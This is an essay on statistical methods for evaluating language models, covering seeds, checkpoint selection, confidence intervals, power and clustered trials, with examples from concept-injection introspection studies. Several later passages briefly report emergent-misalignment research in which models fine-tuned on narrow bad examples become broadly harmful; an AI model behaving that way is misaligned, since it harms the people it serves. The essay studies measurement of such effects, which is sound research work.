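Reinforcement learning researchers have argued about random seeds for years, with prominent critiques by Henderson and colleagues (2018) and Agarwal and colleagues (2021). Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, note that highly cited papers often used one, three or five seeds. They ran eight algorithms on 14 standard problems about 334,000 times each and scored the agent from each run after a fixed number of episodes. They then drew small samples from these results to see how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained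 the true average performance.

The intervals needed between 10 and 100 seeds to become reliable, depending on how the problems were weighted. Those that were reliable at 10 seeds were too wide to tell the algorithms apart. Jordan and colleagues conclude that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computation, and that researchers should rely more on controlled experiments about why an algorithm works.

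Pretraining has the same problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight seeds, even when the order of the data was fixed. But introspection training takes far less compute. Hahami and colleagues updated a small set of added weights 375 times in a full run, so most teams that can train one seed per variant should be able to train five. The 51-point gain they found for the smallest model would probably still appear across five seeds, but differences of a few points between variants might not.

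### What a fixed checkpoint gets wrong

Suppose method A reaches 70% at step 200 and falls to 55% by step 1,000, while method B climbs steadily to 65%. Comparing final checkpoints favours B by 10 points, but a sensible user of A would stop at step 200 and have the better model. Comparing both at step 200 would favour A. Fixing the step in this way guards against bias only if the team chose it before seeing the curves.

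This is a realistic worry for studies of model internals. In Hahami and colleagues' most successful variant, the best epoch was different for each of the three model sizes. With activation oracles, the order of training matters too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle trained on tasks one after another forgot those outside the current group, so its last checkpoint would favour the tasks it was trained on last. Most of the improvement on the paper's tests came within the first 10% of training. An early checkpoint fixed in advance may therefore be enough to show whether a training task helps, but not to measure how good the finished oracle is.

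Where accuracy has levelled off, fixing the last checkpoint costs almost nothing, as in the fine-tuning runs that Chang, Zhang and Wu studied.

### A validation rule fixed in advance

A team can let each run pick its own checkpoint and still measure the method, provided that the rule for picking is part of the method:

1. Before training, write down which checkpoints to save, which layers and strengths to try, which validation concepts to use and how to break ties.
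2. Train several models with different seeds and apply the rule separately to each.
3. Test each chosen checkpoint once on new concepts.
4. Report the result for every run, along with the average and the spread.

If t̂(s) and ĉ(s) are the checkpoint and setting that the rule picks for seed s, the reported average estimates the mean of A(s, t̂(s), ĉ(s)) over seeds, which is the accuracy a user can expect after following the same procedure. A method that peaks early isn't penalized, and a checkpoint that was picked because it scored well by luck has no advantage on the new concepts. Competing methods need the same number of checkpoints, settings and validation trials, and the untrained model should get the same search over layers and strengths.

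The rule for choosing a checkpoint can use a measure other than the accuracy the paper reports. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training data and the learning rate until their models showed a quirk about equally often, and only then compared how easily their tools could find it. On held-out prompts, nearly all versions of a quirk were within 6 points of a reference model.

Validation has to resemble the eventual use, as a neuroscience example shows. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) repeated one training stage with four seeds and kept each run's epoch with the best validation score. That epoch was 24, 35, 56 or 80, and training always ended 40 epochs later, which suggests a fixed stopping rule. The validation scores differed by only 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the exact epoch hardly mattered. Under deployment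 conditions, the stage improved the four models' scores by 0.015 on average, 11 times the standard deviation across seeds.

But validation was a poor guide to which run was best. The model the researchers shipped came second of the four on validation and last in deployment. They could trust the rule to stop each run at a reasonable point, but the average over all four runs described the method better than any single run's score.

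When a team can afford only one training run, as with most large pretrained models, no rule for picking a checkpoint can show how much accuracy would vary across random seeds. The team can still publish the accuracy curve for the whole run, report the accuracy of a checkpoint chosen by a fixed rule, and limit its claim to the model it trained.

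## How many trials are enough, and which interval to report

Once a team has chosen a model, checkpoint and setting, the precision of its reported accuracy depends on how many trials it runs. A few dozen can be enough if the effect is large and the false-positive rate in control trials is close to zero. In Lindsey's study, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of 50 trials and had no false positives in 100 control trials.

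Fisher's exact test measures how strong this evidence is. If the injection made no difference, the ten successes would be equally likely to fall on any of the 150 trials, and all ten would fall among the 50 injected trials about once in 110,000 repetitions. That probability is the p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Even Lindsey's search over many settings can't explain a result this unlikely.

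For a setting fixed in advance, 20 injected trials would probably have been enough. A model with a true success rate of 20% has a 93% chance of succeeding at least twice in 20 trials, and two successes in 20 against none in 100 gives a p-value of 0.027.

All the calculations in this section treat trials as independent, but trials that share a prompt or a concept provide less information than independent ones. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play games, intervals that accounted for this sharing were typically four times as wide as those that ignored it.

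A small study also lets researchers read every reply, which can show whether a rate is misleading. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without telling it that he might inject a concept. Injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but Lindsey found that only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspection. In one of them, the model described grand concert halls after an injection of "amphitheaters". A paper that reported only the rates could have presented the increase as a significant sign of introspection, since the p-value is 0.03 if both figures come from 50 trials.

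Close reading of failed trials can also reveal effects that the score misses. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. That reply counts as an ordinary denial under the scoring rule, though the concept had clearly reached the output. A reader who knows the injected word may see it in vague language, so it would be safer to have someone guess the word from the reply before learning the answer.

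### Four intervals for the same result

Fifty trials can show that a success rate is above zero, but they give only a rough idea of how high it is. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, which can be calculated in several ways. In the formulas below, k is the number of successes in n trials, p̂ = k/n is the observed rate, and z is 1.96.

The normal-approximation interval, also called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate:

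p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 10 successes in 50 trials, the interval runs from 8.9% to 31.1%. The standard error is calculated from the observed rate, so it will be too small if the true rate is low and the observed rate is, by chance, even lower.

The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each possible true rate with the standard error that rate would imply. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z·√(p(1 − p)/n)

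Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 10 of 50, the interval is 11.2% to 33.0%. Its centre is 22.1%, slightly above the observed 20%, because the formula shifts the estimate towards 50%. The shift gets smaller as n grows.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If X is the number of successes in n trials, its ends are the two rates that satisfy

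P(X ≥ k | p_lower) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | p_upper) = 0.025

If the true rate were 10.0%, the probability of ten or more successes in 50 trials would be 2.5%. If it were 33.7%, the probability of ten or fewer would also be 2.5%. The interval therefore runs from 10.0% to 33.7%. In repeated studies, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than they need to be.

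The Beta-binomial interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which true rates seem plausible before the study, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 10 of 50, the distribution is Beta(11, 41) and the interval is 11.3% to 33.1%. Someone who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this range. The other three methods guarantee, exactly or approximately, only how often such intervals would contain the true rate over many studies.

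The table shows the results of all four methods on Lindsey's counts for Opus 4.1. The middle column covers random vectors injected at high strength, which the model detected in 9 of 100 trials.

| Interval | Concepts identified, 10 of 50 | Random vectors noticed, 9 of 100 | False positives, 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 8.9% to 31.1% | 3.4% to 14.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 11.2% to 33.0% | 4.8% to 16.2% | 0% to 3.7% |
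| Clopper-Pearson | 10.0% to 33.7% | 4.2% to 16.4% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Beta-binomial | 11.3% to 33.1% | 4.9% to 16.2% | 0.03% to 3.6% |

For a result of 10 out of 50 trials, every method gives an interval more than 20 percentage points wide, and the endpoints differ by less than 3 points between methods, so running more trials would help far more than switching methods. For 0 false positives in 100 trials, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true false positive rate is certain to be zero.

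Where Lindsey's figures include error bars, the bars show one standard error. For Opus 4.1's success rate, such a bar runs from about 14% to 26%, roughly half the width of any interval in the table. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo points out that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, though readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. He recommends plotting and labelling 95% intervals instead.

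### What zero false positives can rule out

If a model's true false-positive rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n control trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is the rate that makes this probability 2.5%:

p_upper = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7/n

With 100 trials, the upper end is 3.6%. Researchers who want only an upper limit can use 5% in place of 2.5%, which gives a limit of about 3/n, known as the "rule of three".

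One hundred control trials are too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of zero from one of 3.6%. The difference hardly affects the claim that Opus 4.1 can notice injections, since it succeeded on about 20% of injected trials, but it would matter a great deal to someone using the model's reports as an alarm. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations contain an injection. A model that detects 20% of injections would catch 20 of the 100. It would also raise about 356 false alarms if its false-positive rate were 3.6%, and none if the rate were zero.

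To show with the same method that the rate is below 1%, a team would need 368 control trials with no false positives. If there were one false positive, the team would need about 555 trials. Control trials don't require a concept vector or a sweep over layers, so they are often the easiest part of a study to expand. But each one needs a different prompt if the model answers without random sampling.

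### The dispute over normal-approximation error bars

The normal approximation is popular because it is simple and works for any score that is an average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for evaluations of language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. By the central limit theorem, the average score over many independent questions is nearly normally distributed, so a 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller considers bootstrap intervals unnecessary in simple cases. He limits his advice to tests with "a large number of questions" but doesn't say how many.

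Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many current tests are too small for intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). Expert labelling is expensive, so difficult tests often have only tens of questions per task. In their example, a 20-question test of tool use, some models' normal-approximation intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

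To measure the problem, they simulated tests with known answers:

1. Draw a true accuracy at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
2. Simulate 200 tests of a model with that accuracy, at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.
3. Calculate intervals by every method for every simulated test.
4. Repeat this for 100 true accuracies and count how often the intervals contain the true value, which is their coverage.

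That makes 80,000 simulated tests, and Bowyer and colleagues ran the whole experiment five times. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Coverage fell further with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The Wilson and Beta-binomial intervals came close to the intended coverage for every number of questions.

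The average coverage of the normal approximation in this set-up can also be calculated without simulation, and is about 50% with 3 questions, 77% with 10 and 90% with 50. Most of the shortfall comes from tests in which the model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the interval then has no width and almost certainly misses the true value. When all true accuracies are equally likely, all scores are too, so 2 in 101 tests with 100 questions end at 0% or 100%. These two scores account for 1.9 points of the 2.5-point shortfall with 100 questions.

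The figure of 92.5% depends heavily on how often a study gets extreme results. For accuracies not close to 0% or 100%, the normal approximation does well even with fewer than a few hundred questions. In Miller's paper, an invented model scores 83.6% on a programming test with 164 questions. The normal approximation gives an interval of 77.9% to 89.3%, and the Wilson method gives 77.2% to 88.5%. But studies of model internals often report false-positive rates near zero and success rates of a few per cent. If a model detects 3% of injections, a study with 50 trials will have no successes 22% of the time, and the normal approximation then gives an interval of 0% to 0%.

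The simulation also favours the Beta-binomial interval, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. This guarantees that its average coverage is exactly 95%. To test the effect of this match, they also simulated models that tend to be very good or very bad, while keeping the uniform prior for the intervals. Coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal approximation. The Wilson interval does not benefit from a matching prior, so its good coverage is more informative.

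The Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below 95%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated its coverage for many sample sizes and true rates. Coverage was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, but it fell to 89% with 11 trials and a true rate of 95%. The paper prefers the similar Agresti-Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%, though it considers every method it tested reasonable except the normal approximation. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing AI agents that operate computers, recommends Wilson even for three trials. This recommendation is too optimistic, because Wilson's coverage is only 83% with three trials and a true rate of 6%. For a team that has very few trials and needs guaranteed coverage, Clopper-Pearson is the better choice.

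Miller agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues also accept that it is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold. They decline to name a minimum sample size because it depends on the context, and they argue that a method that works at every size makes one unnecessary. This argument is persuasive for a single success rate, because the Wilson and Beta-binomial intervals each take only a line or two of code and agree with the normal approximation on large samples. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) used the Wilson interval because many of its rates were close to zero.

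Normal-approximation methods still have an advantage for more complicated designs, because Miller gives simple formulas for related questions and for two models tested on the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian alternatives for these designs require simulation and explicit assumptions about how much difficulty varies.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a program that chooses an interval based on the type of score and the sample size. From his simulations, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, which supports Bowyer and colleagues on that point. The program reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This is a sensible default for users who may not know the pitfalls, but it would hide some strong results. For example, three successes in ten injected trials, against none in 100 control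 trials, give a p-value of 0.0006 by Fisher's exact test, which is valid at any sample size.

### Planning the number of trials

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new prompt raises the detection rate from 10% to 20%. It runs 50 trials with each prompt and gets 5 detections with the old one and 10 with the new one. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.26. If the prompts were equally good, 15 detections would split at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time. With 5 detections for the old prompt, the new one would need 14, or 28%, for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

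This doesn't show that the prompts are equally good, because the study had little chance of detecting the difference. The power of a study is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two conditions with true rates p₁ and p₂ and different trials in each, the number of trials needed per condition is approximately

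n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Detecting a difference between 20% and 10% this reliably takes 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 trials per condition.

The table gives the numbers for other pairs of rates. The first row comes from an exact calculation, because the formula is unreliable when one rate is zero.

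| True rates | Trials per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20% and 0% | 40 |
| 40% and 20% | 80 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 60% and 50% | 390 |
| 20% and 15% | 900 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. So 50 trials were enough for Lindsey to show that injections have an effect, but would not be enough for most comparisons among settings or concepts. For example, he found that Opus 4.1 identified abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" more often than other kinds of concept. Even with 50 vectors in every category, a true difference of ten percentage points between two categories would usually go undetected.

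A team that wants to estimate a single rate can instead choose the number of trials that gives the interval width it wants. If the true rate is near 20%, the team needs about 250 trials to get within 5 points of it and about 680 to get within 3 points.

Miller gives a version of the sample-size formula for two models that answer the same questions. It separates the variation between questions from the randomness in a model's answers, and collecting several answers per question reduces only the second. In his example, a test has 198 questions whose difficulty varies widely. The smallest difference it can detect with 80% power falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. It would have fallen to 4.2 points if randomness in the answers were the only source of error.

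Every version of the formula needs a guess about the true effect. The smallest difference that would change the team's conclusion is a better choice than the difference observed in a small pilot study, because a pilot that looked promising enough to follow up has probably overestimated the effect. If a ten-point improvement would be worth reporting and a three-point one would not, the team should plan for ten points.

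### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Suppose the new prompt's true detection rate is 20% and the old one's is 10%, and many teams compare them using 50 trials per prompt. Only about 19% of the teams will get a p-value below 0.05 from Fisher's exact test. Those teams will observe an average difference of 20 percentage points, twice the true difference.

The significance threshold causes the exaggeration. With 50 trials per prompt, no difference smaller than 12 points can be significant, and if the old prompt succeeds five times, the new one has to be 18 points ahead. A team that observes the true difference of 10 points therefore gets a non-significant result. The teams that get significant results are mostly those where, by chance, the new prompt did better than its true success rate, the old prompt did worse, or both. If journals and readers pay attention only to significant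 results, the published difference will be about twice the real one, even if every team followed its plan honestly. This is another form of the winner's curse, in which results are selected by p-value instead of by comparing checkpoints.

With 200 trials per prompt, about 80% of teams would get a significant result, and the average difference among those teams would be about 11 points. More trials reduce the exaggeration because a study with high power can usually reach significance without overestimating the difference by chance.

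For the same reason, a surprisingly large effect from a small study deserves extra suspicion. A modest effect can show up in only 50 trials if luck inflates it, and modest effects may be far more common than strong ones, so showing up in so few trials doesn't mean an effect is strong. Publishing the interval with the p-value helps because the interval shows how small the true effect could be. Publishing non-significant comparisons helps more because it removes the selection for significant results.

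This problem affects Opus 4.1's 20% success rate much less. The control rate was so low that four or five successes would have been significant for a setting fixed in advance, so the significance threshold did little to inflate the estimate. Choosing the best layer and strength may have inflated it more.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A team that gets 10 of 50 in one condition and 5 of 50 in the other may decide to run another 50 trials per condition and test again. Because that decision depends on the first result, the second test raises the chance of a false finding. If the two conditions are equally good and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of a false finding in at least one of the two tests is about 8%. With ten equally spaced tests, it is about 19%.

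Ordinary intervals fail for the same reason. A 95% interval contains the true rate in 95% of studies if the sample size is fixed in advance. But the estimate fluctuates as trials accumulate, and at some points the interval misses the true rate. A team that keeps checking the interval and stops at the first striking result selects for those misses. If the team could add trials indefinitely, the interval would eventually exclude the true rate in every study. The estimated effect size will also be too large on average, because the team stops after a lucky run of trials and continues after an unlucky one.

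The simplest defence is to fix the number of trials beforehand. A team that wants to look early can plan a few looks and use a stricter threshold at each one. With ten looks, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.005 each time. A team that has already peeked can treat its existing trials as a pilot and run a new set of fixed size.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more flexible tool, the confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one after each trial, built so that

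P(the true rate lies in C_t for every t) ≥ 0.95

Because the guarantee covers all the intervals at once, the team can stop at any point, for any reason, and report the latest interval. However, the interval at any given number of trials is wider than it would be without the guarantee.

Many Bayesians argue that the reason for stopping doesn't matter. The Beta-binomial interval for 10 successes in 50 trials is 11.3% to 33.1%, whether the team planned 50 trials or stopped there because it liked the result. The probability of the observed sequence is p¹⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰ in both cases, so the data provide the same evidence about the true rate. This reasoning is correct, but it guarantees 95% coverage only on average across many studies, and only if their true rates really follow the prior. For one particular true rate, coverage can be much lower. If the true rate is exactly 10% and the team stops as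 soon as the interval excludes 10%, the final interval won't contain the true rate. A reader who doesn't share the prior therefore has good reason to want to know the stopping rule.

Stopping trials because the estimate is precise enough is much safer than stopping because the result is impressive. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once its Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width. He tried it in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each and a target width of 5 points. It would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials, and the shortened runs' scores differed from the full runs' by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. These differences understate the error somewhat, since each full run includes the trials of the shortened one.

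A narrow interval can still mislead when successes are rare. Suppose a team stops when its 95% Beta-binomial interval is less than 5 points wide. If every trial fails, it will stop after 71 trials. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail 71 times in a row in about half of all studies, so the team would often miss the ability it was looking for. Pilditch's program guards against this by multiplying the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so that it samples for longer. None of his nine settings had a success rate that low, so he tested the safeguard separately.

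## What counts as an independent observation

DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For Anthropic models' scores on this test, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for questions that share a passage. Because the error was about three times as large, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

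In a concept-injection study, twenty trials may inject the same concept, and all the trials may use the same prompt, trained model and judge. If the model detects "bread" easily, most of the twenty "bread" trials will succeed, and the later ones will add little to the first few. Counting them as twenty independent observations is the error that Lazic called pseudoreplication.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

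Suppose each concept has its own true detection rate. Let σ_b² be the variance of those rates between concepts, and σ_w² the average variance of single trials around their own concept's rate. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between concepts:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

In this section, ρ is also the correlation between two trials of the same concept. (Earlier, it stood for the correlation between two checkpoints' errors.) Here, ρ is 0 if all concepts are equally easy, and 1 if the model always detects some concepts and never detects the rest.

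With J concepts and m trials of each, the overall accuracy has a variance of

σ_b²/J + σ_w²/(J·m)

If all J·m trials were independent, the variance would be (σ_b² + σ_w²)/(J·m). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the design effect, a standard quantity in survey sampling:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect.

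At temperature 0, which removes random sampling, repeating a trial adds no information. The correlation between repeats, ρ, is then 1, so 1,000 trials made up of 20 repeats for each of 50 concepts count as 50 independent observations. Repeats can also add little when sampling is random. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), pairs of repeated judgments by the small model Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.97, so two judgments counted as about 1.02 independent ones.

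### What 1,000 injection trials are worth

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B's detection rate for each concept was based on 100 trials. These rates averaged 66.1% for the 242 easy concepts and 8.8% for the 258 hard ones.

If every concept had exactly its group's average rate, the overall rate would be 36.5%, and a single trial would have a variance of 0.365 × 0.635 = 0.232. The variance between concepts would be 0.484 × 0.516 × 0.573² = 0.082, where 0.484 and 0.516 are the two groups' shares of the concepts and 0.573 is the gap between their rates. The intraclass correlation would then be 0.082/0.232, or 0.35.

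A study of the same model with 50 such concepts and 20 trials per concept would have a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.35 = 7.65. Its 1,000 trials would be equivalent to about 130 independent trials, and its standard error would be 4.2 points instead of 1.5.

The researchers split the concepts into two groups by detection rate. They tried many thresholds and kept the one at which a classifier could best tell the groups apart using their concept vectors. Any such split produces a gap in detection rate between the groups, even if the rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the gap alone doesn't show that there are two kinds of concept. Some borderline concepts also landed on the wrong side by chance, which widened the gap, though with 100 trials per concept this probably added only about a percentage point.

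Ignoring the differences within each group matters more, and it makes the correlation too low. Gemma detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 of them. Treating these as separate groups raises the correlation to about 0.39 and lowers the effective sample size to about 118. The paper also reports that Gemma's detection rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 38.2 ± 1.5 points. If the 1.5 is a standard error across the 500 concepts, which fits the spread above, the correlation is about 0.47 and the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

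### More concepts or more repeats

The table below shows five ways to divide 1,000 trials, using the more cautious correlation of 0.35. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be 1.5 points in every row.

| Concepts | Trials per concept | Effective sample size | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 131 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 5 | 417 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 2 | 741 | 1.8 |
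| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 |

Extra repeats reduce only the variance within concepts. With 50 concepts, the effective sample size can never exceed 50/0.35, or about 143, however many trials the team runs. Cutting the repeats per concept from 20 to 10 would halve the number of trials but lower the effective sample size only from 131 to 120.

Repeats still make sense if new concepts are expensive. If adding a concept costs as much as c trials, the most precise design for a given budget has

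m = √(c·(1 − ρ)/ρ)

trials per concept. When a concept costs as much as ten trials and ρ is 0.35, this comes to about four. A team also needs repeats to study individual concepts. The researchers behind *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* wanted to predict each concept's detection rate from its vector, so 100 trials per concept served their purpose well.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make repeats agree. In Miller's example, a true-or-false test, the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly if that chance was above one half and always incorrectly otherwise, which triples the variance to 1/4. If the answer is a single word, reading the model's probability for that word is better. This removes the randomness within questions and, in the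 same example, reduces the total variance by two thirds, as much as unlimited repeats would.

### Two ways to analyse grouped trials

When every concept has the same number of trials, a team can get a valid standard error by averaging the trials of each concept and treating the averages as the data. With 50 concepts, it divides the standard deviation of the 50 averages by √50. For unequal groups, Miller's clustered standard error adds up the errors within each concept before squaring them:

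SE² = (1/n²)·Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²

Here s_ic is the score of trial i on concept c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the total number of trials. If trials on the same concept tend to succeed or fail together, their errors add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

The cluster bootstrap gets an interval by resampling whole concepts:

1. Draw 50 concepts at random from the 50 in the study, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
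2. Take all the trials of each drawn concept, once for every time it was drawn.
3. Calculate the accuracy over these trials.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the accuracies.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this for questions about the same passage and for repeated answers to the same question. An ordinary bootstrap draws single trials, so it would break up the groups and give an interval that is too narrow.

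A hierarchical model describes the differences between concepts explicitly:

1. Give each concept j its own detection rate p_j, and write log(p_j/(1 − p_j)) = μ + a_j.
2. Assume that the a_j come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of τ.
3. Estimate μ and τ from all the trials together.
4. Simulate many new concepts from the fitted distribution, convert their values back to detection rates and average them. Repeat this for other plausible values of μ and τ to get an interval.

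The fourth step is needed because converting μ alone gives the rate for a typical concept, which can be far from the average rate across concepts. A hierarchical model can handle several groupings at once by adding a term for each prompt and each training seed. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a short program for such a model, with one term for the question and one for the session in which the language model answered it.

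The normal distribution in the second step fits Gemma's results poorly, because 63 of its concepts had a detection rate of exactly zero and many others had rates near 100%. Software can also fail without warning. In a simulation for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), a hierarchical model fitted to weakly grouped right-or-wrong answers estimated the variance between groups as zero, so it gave the same results as a model with no groups. A team should therefore check the estimate of τ and compare the resulting interval with one from a cluster bootstrap.

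### Prompts and inputs

Trials usually share more than a concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the 100 trials of each concept used ten prompts that differed only in a number, from "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". Gemma gave no false positives with these prompts, but "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples when none had been injected.

Extra control trials with the original ten numbers would not have revealed this. If each trial number either always or never triggers a false report, ten numbers without false reports count as ten observations, however many replies the researchers sample. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of numbers that trigger false reports then runs from 0% to 31%. The researchers also found no false positives with two reworded prompts, which is better evidence than more replies to the same wording.

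*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) treats the prompt as the unit of analysis. Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples can become broadly harmful, and the paper tests whether removing certain directions from the activations during training prevents this. Without the intervention, 27.7% of 2,100 replies were misaligned, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. If the replies were independent, the interval would be about 26% to 30%. An interval as wide as the reported one would come from about 170 independent replies.

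Even a correctly calculated confidence interval applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found that 20% of sampled answers were misaligned on eight questions they had selected, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Resampling the eight questions could not have corrected for how they were selected.

Observations can be grouped in more than one way at once. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether harmful examples in a prompt make a model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The original experiments reused one set of eight examples, so the researchers drew ten new sets and asked 64 questions with each. Because replies can resemble each other when they share a question or a set of examples, the researchers resampled questions and sets independently and combined the two draws. With financial examples, the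 misalignment rate was 30.0 points higher when the prompt presented them as demonstrations rather than as documents. The interval was 19.8 to 41.1 points, nearly three times as wide as it would be for independent replies.

### Circuits found from a sample of inputs

The same problem affects findings about a model's components. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun. To find one, researchers replace the signal along each connection with its value from an altered input and measure how much the output changes. They average this change over many inputs and keep the connections with the largest averages.

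*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much a connection's effect varies across inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half its mean. With a popular fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean. An average over 100 independent inputs would still be fairly precise, with a standard error of about 5% of the mean in the first case and 10% or more in the second. But a tiny change in that average can move a connection near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

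Méloux and colleagues then resampled the inputs 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56 over three models and three tasks, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The index was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

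New datasets gave more stable circuits than resampling the old one, which is odd because results should vary about as much either way if the datasets are the same size and come from the same source. The new datasets may have been larger or more uniform. The figure for paraphrases is also not directly comparable, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement task. So 0.56 is good evidence that circuits from a single dataset are unstable, but a less certain measure of how unstable they are.

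Changing the search method could alter the circuit even more. On a task about comparing years, two versions of the search in a small Llama model returned circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size. It would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average index over at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

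### A shared judge

If a study uses one judge, its sample size for judges is one, no matter how many replies that judge scores. If the judge marks too many replies correct, every accuracy will be too high by a similar amount, and adding trials or concepts won't reduce the error.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) measured this on MT-Bench, a test of chat replies. For a single score, differences between questions were the largest source of variance. These differences average out over many questions, but the judge's leniency doesn't. With one judge and one reply per question, leniency accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the final score. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) adds that judges can also favour particular systems, and that adding judges can correct this but adding test items can't.

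These results come from judges who rate quality on a scale. Deciding whether a reply reports an injected thought is simpler, so judges probably differ less on that task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* still lists its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, as a possible source of systematic bias. Researchers can check for this with little work by having people, or a second model, score a random sample of the replies.

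### From one model to models in general

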